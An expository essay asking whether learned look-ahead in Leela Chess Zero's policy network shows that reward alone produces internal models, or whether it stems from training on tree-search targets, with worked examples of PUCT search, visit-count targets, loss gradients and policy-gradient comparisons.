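# Look-ahead in chess networks trained on search results: is it evidence that reward alone produces internal models?

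## The claim at stake and the terms it needs

AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero (Leela) are computer programs that play chess better than any human. DeepMind built AlphaZero, and Leela is an open-source program with the same design. Each combines a neural network that assesses a position with a search program that uses the rules of chess to try out continuations before choosing a move. The network also plays well without the search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's network without the search and found that it represents moves from later in the best line of play, and that its choice of the present move depends on those representations.

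Nobody programmed look-ahead into the network, so the finding may seem to show that training a system to play well is enough to make it look ahead. If that held generally, it would answer the old question of whether good performance alone leads a learning agent to form an internal model of the world and plan with it.

### The inference

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether an agent that lacks an explicit model of its environment can nevertheless learn to plan. A positive case would support the following argument:

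1. Someone trains an agent only to do well at a task.
2. Nobody gives the agent an environment model or a planner.
3. Researchers later find a model, or a planning process, inside the agent.
4. So the pressure to do well produced it.
5. So, in general, pressure to do well at tasks of this sort tends to produce models.

Step 4 works by elimination. Training changes a network in response to some signal, so if the only signal was how well the agent did, only that signal can explain the internal model. The step therefore depends heavily on the premise that nobody supplied a planner, either in the network's architecture or in its training data. Step 5 is a generalisation, so it needs more than one case.

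Researchers use how well a network performs to argue about how it works. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained an agent with no model and only standard network parts. They argued that it had many of the characteristics of a planner because it generalised well, learned from relatively little data, and made use of extra time to think. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), Jenner told the podcast host Daniel Filan that the strength of Leela's network was the main reason to expect something interesting inside it.

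### Selection theorems, and why cases are wanted beside them

The same idea has a mathematical form. Wentworth (2021), in *Selection Theorems*, uses the term *selection theorem* for a result about which internal structures a selection process will favour across a broad class of environments. The process might be natural selection, competition for profit, or the training of a neural network. A recent theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, comes close to the claim at stake here. It concerns an agent that accepts many different goals, including chains of sub-goals such as "reach this state, then that one". They prove that if the agent succeeds nearly as often as the best possible agent would, an observer can work out from the agent's choices alone how the environment behaves. The observer sets either-or goals and learns from the half the agent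 pursues which half was more likely to succeed.

Write P for the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, n for the longest chain of sub-goals the agent can handle, and δ for its rate of failure relative to the best possible agent. The error in the recovered value of P is then at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The bound tightens as the chains of sub-goals lengthen. For P = 0.5 and an optimal agent (δ = 0), it falls to 0.1 with chains of 51 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent pursues only goals that its next action can achieve, its choices need not reveal anything about P. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to agents that act partly at random and to agents that cannot observe everything.

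One reason to look inside real systems is that the theorem, as Richens and colleagues point out, establishes that the agent's policy encodes a model but leaves open whether the agent uses that model to plan. Another is that chess fits the theorem's conditions badly. The theorem needs an agent that can take on a range of goals, while Leela's network serves only one, winning. The theorem also assumes that every state is reachable from every other, but in a game of chess a captured piece stays off the board.

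Older theorems also give grounds for caution. Richens and colleagues argue that the "good regulator theorem" of 1970 shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller must respond to each state in a fixed way. A controller that did the same thing in every state would meet this condition, so in their view the theorem does not prove, as many people claim, that whatever controls a system well must contain a model of it. Wentworth accordingly lists empirical checks among the useful kinds of work on selection theorems, and expects to learn most from the checks that fail. But a trained network can serve as a check only if its internal structure was selected for performance.

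### Networks, search and training

A *policy network* takes a position and gives a probability for each legal move. A *value network* takes a position and predicts the result of the game. In Leela the two share all but their final layers. "Move" here means one turn by one player, which chess players call a ply or half-move.

*Tree search* is a procedure outside the network. Guez, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Search with MCTSnets*, describe its three operations: simulate ahead, evaluate the positions reached, and carry those evaluations back to the starting point. AlphaZero and Leela use a version called Monte Carlo tree search. The program follows one line of play after another from the current position, guided by the policy network's probabilities and by how well each move has turned out so far. The value network evaluates each new position the program reaches. As the evaluations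 come back, the program visits the moves that look best more often, and it finally plays the move it has visited most.

*Searchless play* means playing the move the policy network prefers after a single pass, with no tree search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran AlphaZero and Leela in three ways: with the policy network only, with the value network only, and with a search of 400 simulations. In the value-only setting, a program outside the network provides one move of look-ahead by applying the rules to produce the position after every legal move, and the value network then scores each position. Only the policy-only setting is strictly searchless, which is why Jenner and colleagues studied the policy network.

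*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes *model-based* reinforcement learning as learning a model of how the environment changes and then planning with it. (AlphaZero doesn't need to learn the model, because its programmers supply the rules of chess.) In *model-free* training, the agent has only experience and reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. The paper noted that model-free methods were then far behind in chess and Go, which require precise look-ahead. This partly explains why most of the chess networks strong enough to be worth studying were trained with search.

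*Distillation* is training one system to reproduce the outputs of another, usually slower and stronger, system. For example, a network trained only on a search's final answers, not its intermediate steps, might learn to give in one pass an answer that the search reaches after hundreds of passes.

### Models, plans and look-ahead

An *environment model* is anything that predicts what position or state follows from an action. Most of the literature uses the term "world model", but *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) criticizes that term for now covering video generators, learned simulators and much else. The narrower term also distinguishes predicting the next state from representing the current one, which people often conflate. A network may represent the current board without being able to predict the next one. Leela's network receives the current board as input,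 so it would be unsurprising to find the board represented inside it.

*Look-ahead* means choosing a move using internal representations of later moves, along at least one line of play. *Internal search* is more demanding, since it requires the network to compare several lines before it chooses. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction between a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, and search, which involves generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting the best. Bush and colleagues set a standard for planning between the two, requiring the agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence.

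Jenner and colleagues looked for look-ahead in Leela along the *principal variation*, the best line of play for both sides, and did not test whether the network compares alternatives. Jenner told Filan that the group would ideally have found a clear search tree but had to settle for something much broader. Researchers have since disagreed about the stronger claim that the network searches internally. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, presents evidence that it considers several sequences of moves, while the post *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* argues against the claim. Look-ahead along one line does not establish internal search, and neither establishes a complete environment model.

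### How researchers read a network

When a network processes a position, each layer produces a large set of numbers, called its *activations*. A *probe* is a small model that a researcher trains to read a particular fact from those numbers, such as where a piece will land two moves later. A capable enough probe could work out the answer itself, so researchers keep probes simple and compare them with baselines. Jenner and colleagues trained the same probe on a network with random weights, and Bush and colleagues trained theirs on the raw input. If the probe does much better on the trained network's activations than on the baseline, those activations probably contain the information.

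A network may not use information present in its activations, so researchers have to intervene to find out. In *activation patching*, they run the network on a position and on a slightly altered copy, for example with a piece added or removed. They then repeat the original run, replacing one part of the activations with the same part from the altered run. If the probability of the right move falls sharply, that part carried something the output needed. *Ablation* is a cruder method in which researchers delete a component, often by setting it to zero, and compare the effect on performance with that of deleting something else.

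Jenner explained to Filan that probes and interventions have opposite weaknesses. A probe for a future move is clearly about that move, but it shows only a correlation. An intervention shows that some part of the network matters, but it takes a further argument to establish that the part matters *because* it represents a future move. Both methods examine the finished network, so they can support the claim that a model or a planning process is present, but they don't show how it arose.

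### The confound

A *confound* is a second difference between cases that could explain a result credited to the first. Suppose a family moves a child to a new school and hires a private tutor in the same month, and the child's marks go up. The parents credit the school. They may be right, but they can't know from the marks alone, because the tutoring could also explain the improvement.

Leela and AlphaZero, the chess networks that researchers most often name as cases of emergent look-ahead, learned from the outputs of a program that looks ahead. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) explains that AlphaZero's network learns to predict a policy from the statistics of the tree search, and a value from the results of the games. Jenner and colleagues, who found look-ahead in a Leela network, report in an appendix that its developers trained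 it by supervised learning on the output of searches that an earlier model had run. These networks had no planner inside them at the start, but the premise that nobody supplied one is false, or at best true in a sense too narrow for the argument.

This is easy to miss in the literature. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, call the system "entirely self-taught". It did learn without human games or guidance, but the phrase leaves out the search. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, list look-ahead in chess alongside planning in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, as examples of learned algorithms. The grouping is harmless for their purpose, but it becomes a problem when someone counts both as evidence of what reward can do, because the Sokoban agents learned from reward and Leela's policy network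 learned from search. Jenner and colleagues do not draw that conclusion. They offer an existence proof that a network can learn look-ahead, and that claim holds even though the network was trained on search results.

### Two readings

The two readings give different reasons why Leela's network looks ahead. On the first, *selected by performance*, it looks ahead because that is a good way to find strong moves. The search results mattered only as a reliable guide to which moves are strong, and any equally reliable guide would also have led the network to look ahead. On the second, *copied from search*, the network looks ahead because its targets were produced by looking ahead, and matching them closely required something that does a similar job.

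The word "copied" needs qualifying, because the policy network's target for a position is only a list of probabilities, one per move, with no line of play or search tree. The network therefore cannot have copied the search's procedure step by step and must have learned its own, so both readings could be partly right. The search may have made look-ahead learnable by providing a detailed target for every position, whereas reward alone would have provided only a win, draw or loss at the end of a long game. The network may then have learned to look ahead, rather than adding more rules of thumb, because looking ahead is useful.

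The readings lead to different expectations. If training favored look-ahead because it improved performance, look-ahead should also appear in agents that never learned from a search. If the search was essential, such agents should have much less of it or none, and the chess networks should resemble their targets even where the search went wrong. Some evidence on the first point comes from *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, in which Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found parts of an environment model in a Sokoban agent that learned from reward alone. That supports the general claim but doesn't settle how Leela acquired look-ahead.

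## How tree search makes the training targets

Leela's policy network learned to choose moves by matching the visit counts of a tree search. Those counts depend on how the search chooses which move to explore next. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the method for Go in 2017 and published its chess version, AlphaZero, in 2018. Leela uses a variant of that search, which Sandmann and colleagues describe step by step.

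### One move of self-play

Both programs produce their training data by playing against themselves. Before each move, the program runs several hundred *simulations*. A simulation starts from the current position (the *root*) and follows one line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. For every legal move a in a position s, the program stores three numbers:

- P(s, a), the probability that the policy network gives the move
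- N(s, a), the number of times the search has visited it
- Q(s, a), the average of all evaluations so far from positions below it, where 1 means a certain win and −1 a certain loss

At each position along the line, the program follows the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)).

This is the *PUCT* rule. Its first term favours moves that have turned out well. The rest is an exploration bonus, which is larger for moves the policy network rates highly and shrinks as a move gets more visits. The number c sets the bonus's weight. In Leela, c grows slowly with the number of visits, whereas *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) fixes it at 1.5 for a small AlphaZero-style system that learned chess on a single eight-GPU machine.

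Suppose a position has only three legal moves, and the policy network gives 0.60 to a capture, 0.30 to a quiet move and 0.10 to a sacrifice, which gives up a piece for an attack. If 11 of the first 16 simulations went to the capture and 5 to the quiet move, then with c = 1.5 the bonus is now 0.30 for the capture, 0.30 for the quiet move and 0.60 for the sacrifice. An untried move has no average yet, so Braun's system assigns it one slightly below the value of the position before the move. The program will try the sacrifice next unless the capture or the quiet move has a much higher average than that.

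When a simulation reaches a new position, the program adds it to the tree and runs the network on it once. The policy network supplies P for each available move. The value network supplies the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, and the program uses the probability of a win minus that of a loss as its evaluation. If the game has already ended in checkmate, stalemate or a draw by rule, the program scores the position exactly instead of running the network. It then passes the evaluation back up the line to the root, adding one to N and updating Q for each move on the way. Because a good position for one player is bad for the other, the program flips the evaluation's sign at every step.

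Suppose the sacrifice wins by force a few moves later. The value network may rate the position right after the sacrifice poorly because a piece is missing. But deeper simulations reach winning positions, which raises Q for the sacrifice, so the search selects it more often. After 800 simulations, the capture has 40 visits, the quiet move 60 and the sacrifice 700.

We can work backwards from these counts to the moves' evaluations. Each visit to a move lowers its bonus, so the PUCT rule tends to keep the three moves' scores level. At the end of the search, the bonuses are about 0.62 for the capture, 0.21 for the quiet move and 0.01 for the sacrifice. If the averages had been steady for some time, the sacrifice's average must have been about 0.61 higher than the capture's and 0.20 higher than the quiet move's.

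The counts also depend on the policy network's probabilities. If the search had rated all three moves equally, the visits would have stayed close to the ratio 6 : 3 : 1, and the network would have learned nothing new from them. Braun similarly notes that searches that use little compute can mostly repeat the network's initial preference, so they produce many positions but little new information about moves.

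In a match, the program plays the most visited move. In training games, it picks a move at random with probability proportional to N^(1/τ), where τ is a *temperature*. At τ = 1 it would play the sacrifice 87.5% of the time, and at τ = 0.5 about 99%. Leela's developers lower the temperature over the first moves of a game, so that the openings vary. They also add random noise to the policy network's probabilities at the root so that the search explores more.

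### The targets and the loss

The policy network's target, the search target, is the visit counts at the root divided by their total:

π(a) = N(a) / Σ_b N(b).

In Leela, the temperature affects only which move the program plays, not this target. The value network's target for every position in a game is the game's final result, from the perspective of the player to move. Tree search chose the moves for both players, so the value network learns how games tend to end when both sides search.

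Training changes the network so as to reduce its *loss*, a number that grows as the predictions move away from the targets. The main part of the loss in Braun's system is

L = − Σ_a π(a) ln p(a) − Σ_k z_k ln v_k.

Here p(a) is the policy network's probability for move a, and v_k is the value network's probability for result k (win, draw or loss). The target z_k is 1 for the result that occurred and 0 for the others. Each sum is a *cross-entropy*, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. AlphaZero's value network outputs a single number v instead of three probabilities, so its loss replaces the second sum with a squared error, (z − v)². Both parts of the loss train the same layers, so whatever those layers learn for predicting results is also available for choosing moves.

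For the three moves in the example, the policy part of the loss works out as follows.

| Move | Network's probability (p) | Visits | Search target (π) | Contribution to loss | p − π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | 0.60 | 40 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| Quiet move | 0.30 | 60 | 0.075 | 0.09 | 0.225 |
| Sacrifice | 0.10 | 700 | 0.875 | 2.01 | −0.775 |

The cross-entropy is about 2.13, and nearly all of it comes from the sacrifice. A network that matched the target exactly would still have a loss of 0.46, because the target spreads some probability over the other moves.

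The last column gives the direction in which training pushes the network. A policy network first gives each move a score, or *logit*, ℓ(a), and then turns the scores into probabilities with p(a) = e^ℓ(a) / Σ_b e^ℓ(b). Putting this into the policy part of the loss gives

− Σ_a π(a) ℓ(a) + ln Σ_b e^ℓ(b),

and the slope of that expression with respect to the logit of move a is p(a) − π(a), the prediction minus the target. Training moves each logit against its slope, so the capture and the quiet move go down and the sacrifice goes up. If the logits changed by exactly the amounts in the table, a single step would raise the probability of the sacrifice from 0.10 to 0.27. In practice training adjusts weights that all positions share, and each step averages over a large batch of them (2,048 in Braun's system), so the change for any one position is much smaller.

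Every legal move gets its own correction, regardless of which move the program played and who won the game. The corrections also come from the network combined with search, which plays much better than the network alone. Braun measured the finished system on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 400 points corresponds to an expected score of about 91%. It rated 1,658 with no search, 2,456 with 100 simulations per move and 2,925 with 1,000. The searches that produced its training data used between 300 and 800 visits per move. Braun also trained the network more often on positions where the search had substantially changed the network's probabilities. These would include the sacrifice, where looking ahead overturned the network's first choice.

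### How T82 learned

Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in a network called T82-768x15x24h. It has 15 layers, represents each square of the board with 768 numbers, and has 24 attention heads per layer, which move information between squares. Leela Chess Zero's *Best Networks* lists it among the strongest networks the project offers.

In AlphaZero's training loop, the network being trained also guides the searches that produce its targets, so the targets improve as the network does. T82 was instead trained by supervised learning on targets from an earlier model's searches. It played no training games itself, so reward affected it only through games that another network had played.

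Jenner and colleagues consider the objective similar to the usual one, since networks trained in the self-play loop also learn to match the output of a search. The objectives are similar in what the network learns to predict, but T82 is weaker evidence than AlphaZero that reward alone produces look-ahead, because AlphaZero's network at least shaped the games it was trained on and T82 did not.

There is some evidence that the loop also affects skill. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) tested several networks on chess puzzles, including T2, which Jenner and colleagues identify as the version they studied. T80, which has the same architecture, was considerably better at the hardest puzzles when playing without search. Leela's developers credit this improvement to reinforcement learning, but the two networks may have differed in other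 ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Sandmann and colleagues list the search settings of the self-play run that generated T82's training data. Every 100 visits, the program checked how much the distribution of visits was still changing. It stopped searching when the change per visit fell below a small threshold or the total reached 10,000 visits. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the same search on chess puzzles, it typically stopped after 800 to 900 visits.

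Several of the settings directed the search towards moves that the policy network considered unlikely:

- The program flattened the network's probabilities with a temperature of 1.45 before using them. In the three-move example, this would raise the sacrifice from 0.10 to 0.15.
- Random noise had a weight of one tenth in the probabilities at the root.
- The program treated any untried move at the root as a certain win until it had evaluated it. In practice, every legal move therefore got at least one visit.

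These settings make the search less likely to miss a strong move that the network underrates. They also allow the search target to differ sharply from the probabilities the search started with, as it does for the sacrifice.

Jenner and colleagues changed T82 slightly before studying it. The original network receives the seven previous positions as well as the current one, which makes activation patching awkward because an altered position would need an invented history. Leaving out the history usually made little difference, but in some positions it changed the output a great deal, for reasons they could not identify. They therefore trained the network further until it behaved the same with or without a history, and found that it played as well as before. Sandmann and colleagues used the original network for most of their work, including when they repeated the look-ahead tests, so the findings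 do not depend on this extra training.

### The extra targets of later networks

Daniel Monroe and Philip Chalmers, who develop transformer networks for Leela, describe the network that Jenner and colleagues studied as an older version of their own models. Their later design is the Chessformer. For *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), they trained the largest Chessformer on 500 million self-play games from an older reinforcement learning run, in which the search examined 600 nodes (positions in the tree) per move. The new network had no part in producing these games.

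At roughly 200 positions per game, this comes to about 100 billion positions. The network trained for 3.7 million steps on 4,096 positions each, or about 15 billion in total, so it can have seen at most about 15% of them. It had little chance to memorise search results, and Monroe and Chalmers saw no sign of overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples at the expense of new ones. To match the search on unfamiliar positions, the network had to learn something general about which moves a search will favour.

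In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) call a similar procedure "distilling a search-augmented version of one model into another". In early experiments, Chessformers reached virtually the same strength whether they trained on self-play games from another Chessformer or from a convolutional network, an older type that combines information from small neighbourhoods of squares. They conclude that the teacher's strength matters far more than the type of network it uses. This supports the view that a student network learns mainly the results of the search, rather than the tendencies of the network that guided it.

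The 2024 Chessformers learned from several targets besides the usual two. Monroe and Chalmers took the idea from research on Go, where extra targets had made networks learn faster and play better.

| Target | What the network has to predict | Does it concern later positions? |
|---|---|---|
| Search target | The visit counts for the current position, as probabilities | No |
| Softened policy | The same probabilities at temperature 4 | No |
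| Game result | Win, draw or loss | Yes, the end of the game |
| Search value | The search's own estimate of the current position | Only through the search |
| Short-term value | A moving average of estimates from later in the game | Yes, mostly the next few moves |
| Value error | How far the network's own value predictions are from their targets | Only through those targets |

The softened policy makes differences among low-probability moves more visible. In the example, it turns 0.05, 0.075 and 0.875 into about 0.24, 0.27 and 0.49. Training then puts more weight on how the search ranked the moves it mostly ignored, but the target still covers only the move to play now.

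The search value is closer to look-ahead because it evaluates the current position after the search has explored hundreds of continuations. To predict it well, a network has to anticipate what the search would find, but it might do this from features of the current position alone.

Short-term value is the extra target that bears most directly on the future. During self-play, the search estimates the value of every position in the game. The target for a given position is a weighted average of the estimates at later positions, with weights that shrink with distance and an expected depth of 6. For example, if the next position counts as depth 1 and each weight is five-sixths of the one before it, the average depth is 6 and about two-thirds of the weight falls on the next six positions. To predict this average well, the network has to detect when an advantage is likely to grow or disappear within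 a few moves. The target therefore directly encourages the network to represent the near future, independently of the policy target. But it is a single number and doesn't identify any later move.

It is unclear whether T82 had any of these extra targets. Sandmann and colleagues describe three outputs in the released network: the policy, the value, and an estimate of how many moves remain in the game. But developers can remove an output after training. Braun did this with two outputs, and the shared layers kept what they had learned from them. Even without extra targets, T82's value and game-length outputs predict how and when the game will end, though not the moves in between. Both read from the same layers as the policy output.

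A target for the opponent's reply would be a more serious complication, because the network would then have learned to predict a specific later move. David Wu used such a target in 2019 for KataGo, a Go program. Braun's system has a similar one, in which the network learns to predict the search target for the *next* position, where the opponent is to move. If T82 had learned from a target of this kind, it would be no surprise that it represents the opponent's reply internally.

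The losses that Monroe and Chalmers list for their Chessformers include no target for the opponent's reply, and the 2026 Chessformers have only policy and value outputs. It is unclear whether other Leela networks were trained on such a target. According to Leela Chess Zero, T82's successors BT3 and BT4 can have several policy outputs, so one could predict the reply. In T82 itself, the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found mainly concerns the player's own next move after the opponent's reply, and a target for the reply would not have trained the network directly to predict that move.

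## What passes from the search into the network

A network trained on the results of a tree search could learn the search's answers, the knowledge of the rules that went into those answers, or the procedure that produced them. Leela's policy network is trained on the answers. It gets information about the rules only through those answers, and its training data doesn't include the procedure. If the network looks ahead, it uses a method that developed during its own training, although the search may still be the reason one developed.

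### Answers, rules and procedure

The search results used for training take up very little space. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) describes a method close to AlphaZero's for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The search ran 10,000 simulations for each position, and its result fit in a list of numbers well under a kilobyte in size. Braun's training examples likewise contain the position, its legal moves, the search target and the outcome of the game, but not the search tree.

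Very different search trees can produce the same target. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, use a close approximation to the visit counts that depends only on the number of simulations, the average evaluation of each move and the network's initial probabilities. In the three-move example, the 700 simulations of the sacrifice may have passed through hundreds of positions, but they affect the target almost entirely through their average evaluation. A forced checkmate and a slow win of material would produce the same target if their averages matched, so the network can't learn from the target which line wins.

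The search program uses the rules to list the legal moves, work out the position after each one and recognise checkmate. Hardly any of this reaches the network directly. In the systems of Braun and of Monroe and Chalmers, the program even removes illegal moves from the network's output, so the network doesn't have to learn which moves are legal in the current position. T82's original input included the seven previous positions, which are real examples of one position following another, but its policy target did not require it to predict any position from the one before.

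The network can still learn a good deal about the rules from their effect on the answers. Suppose the sacrifice leads to checkmate because the enemy king has no escape square. If we move one pawn so that the king can escape, the search will stop favouring the sacrifice. A network that matches the target in both positions must respond to the escape square. It has therefore learned something about how kings move and what checkmate is, although nobody showed it the position after the sacrifice.

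MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, gets more direct help than Leela. It learns its own model of the environment instead of using the rules. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) explain in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* that its training covers several steps at a time. MuZero starts from a real position, follows the moves the players made, and has to predict the reward, the value and the search target at each step. Those targets train it to follow a line of play, whereas Leela's policy target concerns one position at a time.

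The training data does not contain the search procedure, and T82 could not carry it out anyway. T82 has 15 layers and computes its output in a single pass, whereas the search behind a typical target ran an entire network several hundred times. Any internal procedure that reproduces the search's results must therefore be much shorter than the search, and it must come from gradient descent, which reduces the loss by making many small adjustments to the network's weights.

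The target does retain some of the search's exploration. Frankston and Howard give the example of two slot machines that pay either +1 or −1, where one pays +1 on 60% of plays and the other on 40%. A search with the PUCT rule keeps trying the worse machine, though less and less often. With equal starting probabilities and c = 1, their formula gives it about 8% of the visits after 200 simulations and 4% after 800. A network that matched the target would give the worse machine the same share, even though exploration doesn't help a player that doesn't search. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, therefore call the visit counts a noisy stand-in for the best move in searchless play.

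### Why the answers still favour look-ahead

A chess student might work through thousands of puzzles with an answer key that gives only the first move. The key contains no reasoning, so the student has to find a method alone, but might never have found one without the key. The search may have played a similar role for Leela's network.

Training on search targets encourages look-ahead because the targets depend on what happens later in the game. Where the search finds that a sacrifice is better than a capture, a network that relied on simple rules of thumb would often rate the capture higher, and its loss would be high. To reduce the loss on many such positions, the network needs internal features that predict what a search would find, and representing the moves that follow is one way to get them. The search also calculates consequences with the exact rules, so its targets have fewer errors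 than the network's own guesses would, and it provides a target for every position played in the training games.

Anthony and colleagues argue that in ordinary deep reinforcement learning, the network has to both discover good plans and generalise them to new positions. In their method, the search discovers the plans and the network only generalises them. The search can also find strong sequences of moves far from anything the network would currently play. Their method trained a stronger Hex player than REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that learns from reward.

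Detailed targets also help. Anthony and colleagues trained one network to predict only the move that the search chose, and another to match the full distribution of the search's visits. The two networks predicted the chosen move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the second was 50 Elo points stronger (give or take 13) because it had learned which mistakes were more harmful.

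*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* reports a similar comparison in chess. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish, a leading chess engine that searches differently from AlphaZero, to label positions from human games. A small network that learned only Stockfish's best move solved 65.7% of a set of puzzles, while one that learned Stockfish's evaluation of every legal move solved 83.3%. The difference largely disappeared when both networks trained on the same number of labels, so most of it seems to come from the second network having more of them. This is consistent with the case for training on search results, since a search can produce many labels.

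### The same position under a policy gradient

A *policy gradient* method has no search. The agent plays, and training raises the probability of moves that led to more reward than expected. To compare this with the search target, suppose that in the three-move example the sacrifice wins and earns a reward of 1, while the capture and the quiet move earn 0. The average reward is then

J = Σ_a p(a) v(a) = 0.10,

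where p(a) is the probability of move a and v(a) is the reward that follows it. The slope of J with respect to the logit of move a is

p(a) · (v(a) − J).

For the sacrifice this is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, for the capture −0.06, and for the quiet move −0.03. Training therefore changes the three logits in the same directions as the search target did. But the push on the sacrifice now contains the sacrifice's own probability as a factor, so it nearly vanishes when that probability is very low. The push from the search target, π(a) − p(a), grows slightly as the probability falls.

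| Probability of the sacrifice | Average push from reward, p(1 − p) | Push from a search target of 0.875 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.775 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.865 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.874 |

In the first row, the push from the search target is almost nine times the push from reward. That ratio doesn't measure the methods' relative learning speeds, because the size of the reward push depends on the units of reward. If a win earned 100 instead of 1, every number in the reward column would be 100 times larger. Programmers also choose the step size separately for each method. Both choices multiply a whole column by the same number, so they don't affect how the push changes from one row to the next. When the sacrifice's probability falls from 0.10 to 0.001, the push from reward shrinks about 90-fold, and the push from the search target doesn't shrink.

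The reward column also gives averages over many games. In any one game the agent makes only one move in the position, and it tries the sacrifice only one time in ten. Miłosz and colleagues point out that if a move's probability reaches zero, the agent never observes its reward again and no gradient can raise the probability. When they fine-tuned a Leela network on reward, it recovered none of the puzzle solutions it had given a probability below about 0.05. The usual remedy is an *entropy bonus*, an extra reward for keeping the probabilities spread out, but this encourages bad moves as much as promising ones.

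The example also favors the policy gradient by assuming that the agent will go on to win after the sacrifice. Suppose that winning takes two more accurate moves and the agent finds each of them half the time. The sacrifice then earns an average reward of 0.25, and the push falls from 0.09 to 0.0225. A search can find the later moves in its tree before the agent has learned to play them in a game.

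The search target has a weakness of its own, since it favours the sacrifice only if the search discovers the win. Suppose that after one visit the sacrifice's average is 0.7 below the best score among the other moves, because a piece is missing. The program will return to it only when the exploration bonus makes up the difference, which requires

c · P · √N / 2 > 0.7.

With c = 1.5, this takes about 87 simulations if the policy network gives the sacrifice a probability of 0.10, but about 8,700 if it gives 0.01. In the second case, a search of 800 simulations would miss the win, and training on its result would keep the sacrifice's probability low. So the search target also depends on the network's probabilities, but through a threshold. Training pushes the network towards the sacrifice at almost full strength if the move's probability is above the threshold, and not at all if it is below.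 The extra exploration in Leela's self-play settings lowers the threshold but does not remove it.

### Is the difference only one of degree?

In AlphaZero, the network guides the search whose results it is trained on. Anthony and colleagues call this loop *expert iteration*, with the search as the "expert" and the network as the "apprentice".

Their Hex experiments show both halves of the loop. They started with a search that used no neural network and evaluated positions by playing random moves to the end of the game. After training on about 400,000 of its decisions, the apprentice won 87 of 162 games against that search without doing any searching itself. When the apprentice guided the search, the combination won 97% of its games against the original search. They supplied no expert knowledge of Hex beyond the rules.

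This makes expert iteration look like ordinary reinforcement learning with a more powerful update. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes it as a form of approximate policy iteration, a standard family of methods that repeatedly improve a policy and then learn the improved version. These methods usually improve the policy by looking one step ahead, while AlphaZero looks many steps ahead. On this view, the search target is a good estimate of how the network should change to win more, so a network trained on it was still selected for performance.

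Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, make the connection mathematical. They show that AlphaZero's visit counts approximate the probabilities y that maximise

Σ_a y(a) Q(a) − λ · KL(P, y), with λ = c √N / (|A| + N).

The first term is the average evaluation of the moves under the new probabilities y. The second is a penalty for departing from the policy network's probabilities P, where KL(P, y) = Σ_a P(a) ln(P(a)/y(a)) measures the difference between the two distributions. |A| is the number of legal moves and N is the number of simulations. The penalty's weight λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so after a longer search y depends more on the search's evaluations and less on P.

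The exact solution is

π̄(a) = λ P(a) / (α − Q(a)),

where α is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Frankston and Howard show that this is the distribution at which every move has the same PUCT score (ignoring the 1 that the rule adds to each visit count). Grill and colleagues prove that each new simulation goes to a move whose share of the visits is no higher than its share in the exact solution, so the visit counts keep moving towards that solution.

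The formula also explains why the right-hand column of the table barely changes. Once the search has found that a move is good, the network's initial probability for that move has little effect. In the three-move example, λ is about 0.053 after 800 simulations. If we keep the earlier evaluations and lower the sacrifice's initial probability from 0.10 to 0.001, the formula's value for the sacrifice falls only from 0.87 to 0.85.

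According to Grill and colleagues, a policy gradient update is a single small step towards the solution of an objective of this kind. AlphaZero approximates the full solution and then trains the network to match it. The two methods thus use their evaluations of the moves in similar ways, but AlphaZero goes further in each update.

The visit counts follow the formula only approximately. If the evaluations stay fixed, no move's share can differ from the exact solution by more than (|A| − 1) / (|A| + N). For 800 simulations, that is 0.0025 with three moves and about 0.035 with 30, a typical number in chess. In a real search the evaluations keep changing, and a discovery near the end may barely affect the counts. A move that the search never tries cannot improve. Grill and colleagues tested the exact solution against visit counts in MuZero on the video game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions.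 The exact solution performed much better with 5 simulations per move, but the two performed similarly from about 24 simulations upward.

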